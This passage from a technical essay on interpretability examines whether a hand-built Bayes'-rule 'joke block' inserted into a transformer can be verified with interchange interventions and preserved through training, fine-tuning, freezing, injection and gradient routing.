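Later layers may also cancel the block's output. The developer can test this by adding 0.1 to the output and tracking the change along v through the remaining layers. If only 0.02 remains after the last layer, later layers have removed 80% of it. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a layer may have used the number before clearing the direction for something else. But if the model's answer doesn't change either, the block has no influence on the answer.

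These tests require the developer to guess where a duplicate might be or which passages would reveal one. In a model with thousands of feed-forward neurons per layer, the developer could easily miss a duplicate that works only on unusual passages.

### When interventions mislead

The most serious objection to interchange interventions is that searching for the right place to intervene can itself create the effect. Makelov and colleagues explain how this happens with two directions in a network's activations. The first differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second can change the answer but is the same for both inputs.

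Suppose a joke produces the activation (1, 0) and a serious remark produces (−1, 0). The network's answer depends only on the second number, which is 0 in both cases. A researcher then copies the joke's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 into the serious remark. The two activations differ by √2 along this direction, so the intervention adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). This changes the second number from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. The researcher might conclude that the diagonal direction represents jokes, although the network does not use it to distinguish jokes from serious remarks.

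This mistake is easy to make in feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. They identified a direction in one feed-forward layer that appeared to encode the positions of the names, though earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

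In a reply to this work, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that a real representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions does not by itself make an intervention misleading. But an intervention can mislead even without using ignored directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched the residual stream with a slightly more flexible linear method and made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't normally follow one.

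Their second case is more worrying because the result looked plausible. The method seemed to find where Llama 3.1 8B stores the carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. But removing the two dimensions it found reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. An intervention can thus control an answer through dimensions whose removal barely lowers accuracy.

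The objection is much stronger for nonlinear methods. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables and back. They prove that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible answer is produced by some activation. A map can then identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do and select an activation that produces the required answer, so the map itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

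This also happened in practice on the task with Juana and Kristi, where the maps reached a perfect interchange score with language models that had only random weights. The maps did much worse with names not in their training data. This suggests a partial remedy, which is to test an alignment on new kinds of examples and to distrust one that works equally well on an untrained network.

A developer who has specified the encoding has a better reply, because there is no map to fit. The directions u₁, u₂ and v and their scales were fixed before the main training, so the intervention directly tests whether the answer changes as predicted. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not reveal where the network represents each variable. For a prepared block, the specification already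 gives the directions to check.

This advantage disappears if the developer lets adapters learn the encoding, or if the main training moves the clues to other directions and someone has to search for them. The result then needs the same controls as any other search, including ablation and a comparison with random weights.

### What do the inputs mean?

A block can pass all these tests and still not estimate the probability of a joke. Suppose jokes in the test passages usually end with an exclamation mark, and attention has learned to write a large number along u₁ whenever that mark appears. The block would combine this number correctly with the second clue, and every swap would give the predicted answer, even though the number represents punctuation.

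Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. The third is easier to check in a block than in an ordinary network, because the developer specified the block's function in advance and can count any departure from it as an error. An ordinary network's mistakes can always be redescribed as correct steps of a slightly different algorithm.

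This defines a mistake in the arithmetic, but not a mistake in the inputs. Geiger and colleagues explicitly set aside how a system's inputs get their meaning and study only what happens between inputs and outputs.

The developer can at least test whether the first number, a, tracks jokes or exclamation marks, using serious passages with exclamation marks and jokes without them. If a tracks jokes, its size still has to be right. Among passages where a alone implies a 0.8 probability of a joke, human readers should judge about 80% to be jokes.

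The two inputs can also pass this test separately and fail together. Bayes' rule adds their log-odds only if the clues are independent. If both numbers come from the same exclamation mark and each implies 0.8, the right answer is still 0.8, but the block returns

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.941

Neither substitution nor an interchange intervention would reveal the problem, because the formula gives the same wrong answer as the block. Counting jokes would reveal it, because among 100 passages for which the block returns 0.941, readers would find about 80 jokes instead of 94, a difference much too large to be chance. The result applies only to text like those passages, since two clues that are independent in conversations may come from the same words in advertisements.

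## Does the function survive later training, and can it be held in place?

Even if the joke block passes every check when the developer inserts it, the main training then adjusts its weights along with all the others, perhaps 100,000 times. The usual training objective has no term for σ(a + b).

### Why training might change a correct block

The objective measures only how well the model predicts the next token. Training therefore changes the block in ways that improve the predictions, even if the block no longer follows Bayes' rule, and nothing in the objective reverses changes that don't affect the predictions.

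Some departures from the specification would be improvements. In the example of the two clues that came from one exclamation mark, the block returned 0.941 instead of 0.8. A block that computed σ(w(a + b)) with w = 0.5 would return exactly 0.8. For independent clues, the right value of w is 1. Ordinary text contains both independent and related clues, so training will probably move w to a value between 0.5 and 1, and the model will recognise jokes better even though the block no longer meets its specification.

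Other changes don't affect the model's predictions. For example, attention could write both log-odds at twice their proper size while the block halved its input weights. Nothing in the objective favours the original scale, so random variation between batches of training text can move the weights away from it.

The neurons may also be more useful for something else. If only one token in 10,000 depends on two clues about a joke, the block's neurons still add to the residual stream at the other 9,999 positions, and training can adapt them to improve predictions there.

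If the model finds another way to combine the clues, the block's weights may shrink toward zero. Most language models train with weight decay, which reduces weights slightly at every step. With an average learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.99997, so a weight that no prediction depends on would shrink to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps.

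### A small network inside a larger one

The most direct test of survival so far used Domineering, a board game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. A researcher trained a small transformer to evaluate positions and choose moves on a 16 × 16 board. The transformer also had to predict the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal moves in each of the board's sixteen 4 × 4 sectors.

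The researcher then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one and filled the rest with random weights. The new neurons and attention heads in those three layers started with zero output weights, so the copied parts initially worked as before. The larger network trained only on the game, with no reward for keeping the sector numbers. After training, a linear probe at the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in those numbers, compared with about 28% in a large network that started from entirely random weights. Both figures are averages over three random seeds.

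The researcher also inserted a small network that had learned the game without the sector numbers. The probe did worse on the resulting models than on the random-start baseline, so inserting a trained network is not enough to raise the score. This makes it more likely that the difference came from the sector training.

Even so, 33% is low. The inserted network had encoded the sector numbers well enough to predict them, so later training must have erased most of that encoding. The gap between the models was also still shrinking when training stopped. A power-law curve and an exponential curve fitted the decline about equally well, but the power law predicted that the gap would vanish and the exponential predicted that some of it would remain. The power law gave better forecasts when the curves were fitted to the first 20% of the training steps, and the exponential did when they were fitted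 to the first 60%. The researcher guessed that the gap would settle a little above four percentage points.

This is weak evidence about the joke block. It comes from a board game, and the researcher inserted whole layers, including attention. The probe measured only whether certain numbers were readable, not whether any function had survived or whether the network used the numbers. A gap can also shrink because the baseline learns the same encoding on its own. The developer of the joke block could avoid this ambiguity by comparing the block's outputs with the formula at regular intervals during training. The experiment does show that a useful start can fade, since the networks with an inserted part learned the game faster than the baseline but lost most of the encoding they had started with.

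### Fine-tuning often leaves old abilities intact

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually changes the weights much less. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning affects a known ability in models compiled with Tracr and in models trained on strings from a formal grammar. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

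Models that had rarely counted b's before seem to have taken this shortcut. They soon became much worse at counting a's when asked. But when the fine-tuning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons made them better at counting a's again and worse at the new task. A linear probe could usually still read the number of a's from the model's layers. Jain and colleagues call the small added change a "wrapper" because it alters what the model does with an old ability but leaves the ability largely intact.

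The compiled models gave a similar result. They attended to the a's before fine-tuning and still did after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. A higher learning rate changed this pattern only when the training data did not allow the shortcut.

Jain and colleagues also tested how quickly retraining restored the old ability to count a's. If the model had often counted b's before fine-tuning, recovery took 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had rarely done so, recovery took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count only b's. The second result is weaker evidence that the ability survived, since the model needed two thirds as much training as one that had never had it.

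They found the same tendency in language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the fine-tuning method and learning rate. A control model that had never trained on twists reached 31%. More recent work is consistent with this, finding that narrow fine-tuning often leaves a fairly constant shift in a model's activations, which researchers can detect even on unrelated web text.

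A developer could therefore reasonably hope that the joke block would survive ordinary fine-tuning. However, Jain and colleagues' results are little evidence about whether it would survive the main training, where the learning rate is high and the layers around the block start from random weights. They used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in the original training, and the higher of the two generally changed the models more. Their models also already had other parts that used the old ability.

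Wrappers also create a problem that checking the block alone would miss. If fine-tuning taught the model to treat fewer remarks as jokes, a few neurons after the block could subtract a fixed amount from its output. The block would still compute Bayes' rule correctly, but the model would act on the altered output.

### Freezing the weights

Freezing the block guarantees that its arithmetic won't change, but then everything else has to adapt to it. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* gives an extreme example of how far this can go, because only the embeddings of its transformers could adapt. The table shows median test accuracy over ten random starts, in percent, for two-layer models whose residual stream had 1,024 or 16 dimensions:

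| Task | Frozen, 1,024 dimensions | Frozen, 16 dimensions | Fully trained, 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding a marked value | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking brackets | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

The proposed explanation for these results is that training finds embeddings that keep the activations within a small subspace where the random weights already perform the task. A wide network has more such subspaces than a narrow one, so the frozen models need far more dimensions than fully trained ones.

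On children's stories, a frozen model with 512 dimensions had a loss of 2.64, while fully trained models reached 1.35. The frozen model therefore gave the correct next token about 3.6 times less probability on average. A fully trained model with only 32 dimensions did about as well as the frozen one, with about 0.7 million trainable weights compared with the frozen model's 10 million.

These results are encouraging for a frozen block because they show that trainable parts can learn to use weights that never adapt to them. However, the trainable parts do this by changing the encoding. Nobody designed the random weights to add numbers or check brackets, but they came to do both because training chose suitable input and output vectors. Training could likewise find an encoding that makes a frozen σ(a + b) useful for something unrelated to jokes.

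Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze only the feed-forward layers at random values and trained everything else. With up to 30 key-value pairs to search, both this model and a fully trained one returned the value paired with a given key 100% of the time. On a harder task that required following a chain of such lookups, the partly frozen model scored 99.89% and the fully trained one 99.99%. Random feed-forward layers add their output to the residual stream at every position, so the rest of the model must have learned to use that output or work around it. The rest of a model could also learn to work around a frozen joke block, which would then stay intact but have no influence on the model's answers.

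The model with frozen feed-forward layers was much worse at memorising random associations, learning 19% of about 262,000 pairings, while the fully trained model learned them all. Having fewer trainable weights explains only part of the difference, since the frozen model also stored less information per trainable weight, 1.13 bits compared with 2.98. Freezing all the feed-forward layers is therefore a serious drawback when a model has many facts to store. Dong and colleagues also compared several designs on ordinary text but did not include one with frozen feed-forward layers, so their results don't show how much freezing would hurt a language model's performance.

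A frozen block also cannot follow an encoding that shifts during training. One untested alternative is to rewrite the block at intervals, so that it always carries out the same function in the current encoding. This would be practical if the developer could calculate the new weights quickly. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for a layer that stores F pairs of keys kᵢ and values vᵢ:

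φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx), B = (1/F) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

This is a bilinear layer with random matrices A and G, and its output is Bφ(x). When x is one of the keys, the output is a mixture of all the values. If the keys have length one, the weight of each value is on average proportional to (kᵢ·x)². The value of a wrong key whose dot product with the right one is 0.1 therefore gets, on average, 1% of the right value's weight.

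The formula works well for keys that have little in common, but the joke block's keys overlap. Suppose the layer stores the earlier lookup table of 81 combinations of rounded clues. Two combinations that share a clue might have a dot product of 0.5, which gives the wrong value a quarter of the weight of the right one. Each combination shares a clue with 16 others, whose values would together outweigh the correct one four to one. A least-squares fit, like the one Garcia and colleagues use, should greatly reduce this blurring and might still be fast enough to repeat during training.

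### Adding the function to a trained model

The developer can avoid exposing the function to the main training by adding it afterwards. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, did this with GPT-2-large and three programs written in RASP. One program checks whether each of three bracket types balances separately, allowing different types to overlap. Another counts the x's in a string, and the third adds two numbers. The researchers compiled each program into a small transformer with Tracr, then fine-tuned GPT-2-large so that its residual stream would contain the compiled model's variables.

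The training objective had three parts with equal weight:

L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

The first part, L_CE, rewards correct answers on the task. The middle part compares the two models layer by layer. A trainable matrix translates GPT-2's stream into the compiled model's format, and this part of the loss averages 1 − cos(translated stream, compiled stream) over the compiled model's layers. The value for a layer is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The last part, L_KL, penalises any change in the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

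Vergara-Browne and Soto added another constraint to make the model rely on these variables. After the last matched layer, they kept the part of the stream that the matrix reads and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another example. During training, the model could then reliably get its answer only from the part that held the program's variables.

After training, the researchers could use the matrix to read the program's variables for a given text, such as how many round brackets were still open at each position. Adding noise to the part of the stream that held the answer reduced accuracy more than adding noise in random directions, which suggests that the model used that part. This result doesn't show that the model calculated the answer in the same steps as the program.

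On inputs like those in training, accuracy was 99.9% for brackets, 99.2% for counting and 95.0% for addition. Plain fine-tuning, which used the same losses for the task and for web text but no program, scored 100.0%, 99.8% and 99.7%. The more informative comparison is on unfamiliar inputs, because a model that really followed the program should succeed wherever the program does. The table gives accuracy in percent:

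| Unfamiliar input | Compiled program solves it | Plain fine-tuning | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets with the last one missing | Yes | 75.3 | 96.6 |
| Bracket strings three times as long | No | 88.6 | 98.5 |
| Brackets of a fourth type | No | 84.3 | 99.1 |
| Addition with repeated carrying | Yes | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| Addition of four-digit numbers | No | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Addition of decimals | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
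| Counting in strings of x's only | Yes | 33.3 | 21.9 |
| Counting with other letters changed | Yes | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Counting in strings three times as long | No | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The model does well on the bracket task, but it also scores 99.1% with a fourth type of bracket that the compiled program can't handle, so its advantage there must come from something other than exact execution of the program. The counting results are clearer evidence against exact execution, because the program would count a string of x's perfectly, while the model gets about one in five right. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably doesn't represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data. The joke block could likewise contain the right quantities on familiar passages without having a general rule for combining them.

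The injected programs hardly affected the model's language ability. On a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original 58.8%. Perplexity on Shakespeare rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4, although a perplexity near 570 is already very poor. Accuracy at classifying film reviews, originally 67.4%, ranged from 64.0% to 75.2%. These changes may be noise, because plain fine-tuning also changed accuracy by several points and each experiment used a single random seed.

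The method doesn't specify which components should carry out the program, so a given step may take place in attention, in a feed-forward layer, or across several layers of both kinds. Vergara-Browne and Soto also did not remove the program's loss and continue training, so we don't know whether the variables would survive without it.

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, used an extra loss for a simpler purpose. They fine-tuned a language model so that 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in its residual stream would indicate which concepts were needed for the upcoming text. They intended these dimensions only as labels for people to read, but the model came to rely on them when generating text. In another experiment, researchers trained a transformer to represent the concept "red" at a chosen location in its residual stream. Similar colours ended up nearby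 in a sensible order, and the model's accuracy did not fall.

Both results suggest that a developer could hold u₁ and u₂ in place with little downside. However, the joke block needs a number of the right size for each clue, not just a label for "joke".

### Constraints during the main training

If the block has to be present from the start, the developer can add a penalty for departing from the formula. How much this helps depends on how much the text rewards a departure. Suppose that, without a penalty, training would settle on σ(w(a + b)) with w = 0.6, and that moving w away from 0.6 adds (k/2)(w − 0.6)² to the loss on text. The developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)(w − 1)². The total is smallest when

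w = (0.6k + λ)/(k + λ)

If λ equals k, w settles at 0.8, and the block returns 0.857 instead of 0.903 for clues of 0.8 and 0.7. If λ is nine times k, w settles at 0.96. If the developer dropped the penalty later in training, w would start to move back toward 0.6.

The penalty needs little computation, because a program can test fifty neurons on synthetic inputs without running the rest of the model. For the same reason, the penalty can't ensure that the model uses the block or gives it meaningful inputs.

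Interchange intervention training addresses use and meaning by adding the swaps from the previous section to the training objective. Vergara-Browne and Soto describe an early version, developed in 2022 by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, that requires a network to represent the variables of a chosen causal model and reproduce the causal relationships among them. In the earlier swap between two joke passages, for example, the developer would penalise any answer other than 0.368. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that training on causal structure this way might overcome their own method's poor results on unfamiliar inputs.

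Each training example now requires running the model on both passages, which takes at least twice the usual computation. The developer also has to know both clues, which restricts the method to generated passages. A model might learn to use the block on generated passages and handle ordinary text another way.

Even if every swap gives the right answer, another part of the model may still influence the judgement. A stricter form of the training therefore also swaps activations that the specification leaves out and penalises any change in the answer. If a distant feed-forward layer repeated the joke calculation, swapping in that layer's output from another passage would change the answer, and training would reduce the layer's influence.

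Unlike the block itself, the stricter form penalises useful evidence that the specification omits, as well as duplicates. A model might detect that the speaker has told the same story before and use this as a third clue, but the penalty would train it to ignore the clue. That may be acceptable for a small model built to test interpretability methods, but the developer of a language model would have to list everything that may legitimately affect the judgement, which is much harder than writing down Bayes' rule.

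Gradient routing controls which weights may learn from which data. In ordinary training, each example adjusts every weight according to its gradient. Here, the developer multiplies the gradient for each weight by 0 or 1, depending on the example:

new weight = old weight − η × m(example) × gradient

where η is the learning rate. For the joke block, m would be 0 on ordinary text, so other uses couldn't take over its neurons. On generated passages with known clues it would be 1, so the block could still adapt if the encoding shifted. The developer could also set m to 0 for all other feed-forward neurons on the generated passages, which would make them less likely to learn a duplicate. They could still learn one from the jokes in ordinary text, where nobody has marked the clues. Weight decay doesn't depend on the gradient, so the developer would have to switch it off for the block separately.

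A more drastic option is to restrict the architecture so that training can produce only functions that people can read. For example, each feed-forward layer could be limited to two inputs, each rounded to one of 32 values. A program could then write out whatever the layer learned as a table with 1,024 rows. A third input would increase this to 32,768 rows. The restriction makes the layer readable but doesn't determine what it learns, so the developer would still have to fix the table to obtain Bayes' rule. It is also a serious limitation, because an ordinary feed-forward layer takes hundreds of continuous inputs. If the developer needs only one exact function, it is simpler to write σ(a + b) into the model's code as a fixed operation, which has no weights for training to change.

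### Does built-in structure lose to scale?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton argued that general methods that benefit from growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. For this reason, the researcher who ran the Domineering experiment avoided a permanent loss for the sector numbers, expecting it to harm the larger network in the long run. The researcher also thought the computing power used on the small network would usually be better used on the main one.

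Reserving neurons for a single small block should have a negligible direct effect on the rest of the model. Fifty neurons in GPT-2 small have 76,800 input and output weights, about 0.06% of the model. If each weight could otherwise store 2.98 bits, as in the fully trained model of Dong and colleagues, together they would hold about 25,000 of the random pairings in that experiment. Since Gerber's model lost only 0.06 from halving its feed-forward layers, reserving one neuron in 700 would probably have no measurable effect. A library of 100 such blocks would take up 14% of the neurons, which might have a noticeable effect.

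Softmax is also a built-in function, and language models thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small still use it. So Sutton's argument can't mean that every built-in function eventually harms a model.

Every prediction passes through softmax, but a larger model can stop relying on the joke block. With more data, it can learn when two clues overlap, how much a third clue adds and which speakers tend to be serious, and a calculation that uses all this will predict better than σ(a + b). Keeping the block would then barely affect the model's performance, but the block would explain almost none of its predictions. The developer could force the model to keep using the block only by preventing it from learning the better calculation, and this restriction would hurt performance more as the model grew.

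The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that are only approximately true of the world, such as the assumption that two clues are independent, than against functions that are correct by definition. For example, dividing each number in a set of positive numbers by their sum is the right way to turn them into probabilities while preserving their ratios, however much data the model has seen, so a block that does this would be less likely to become obsolete.
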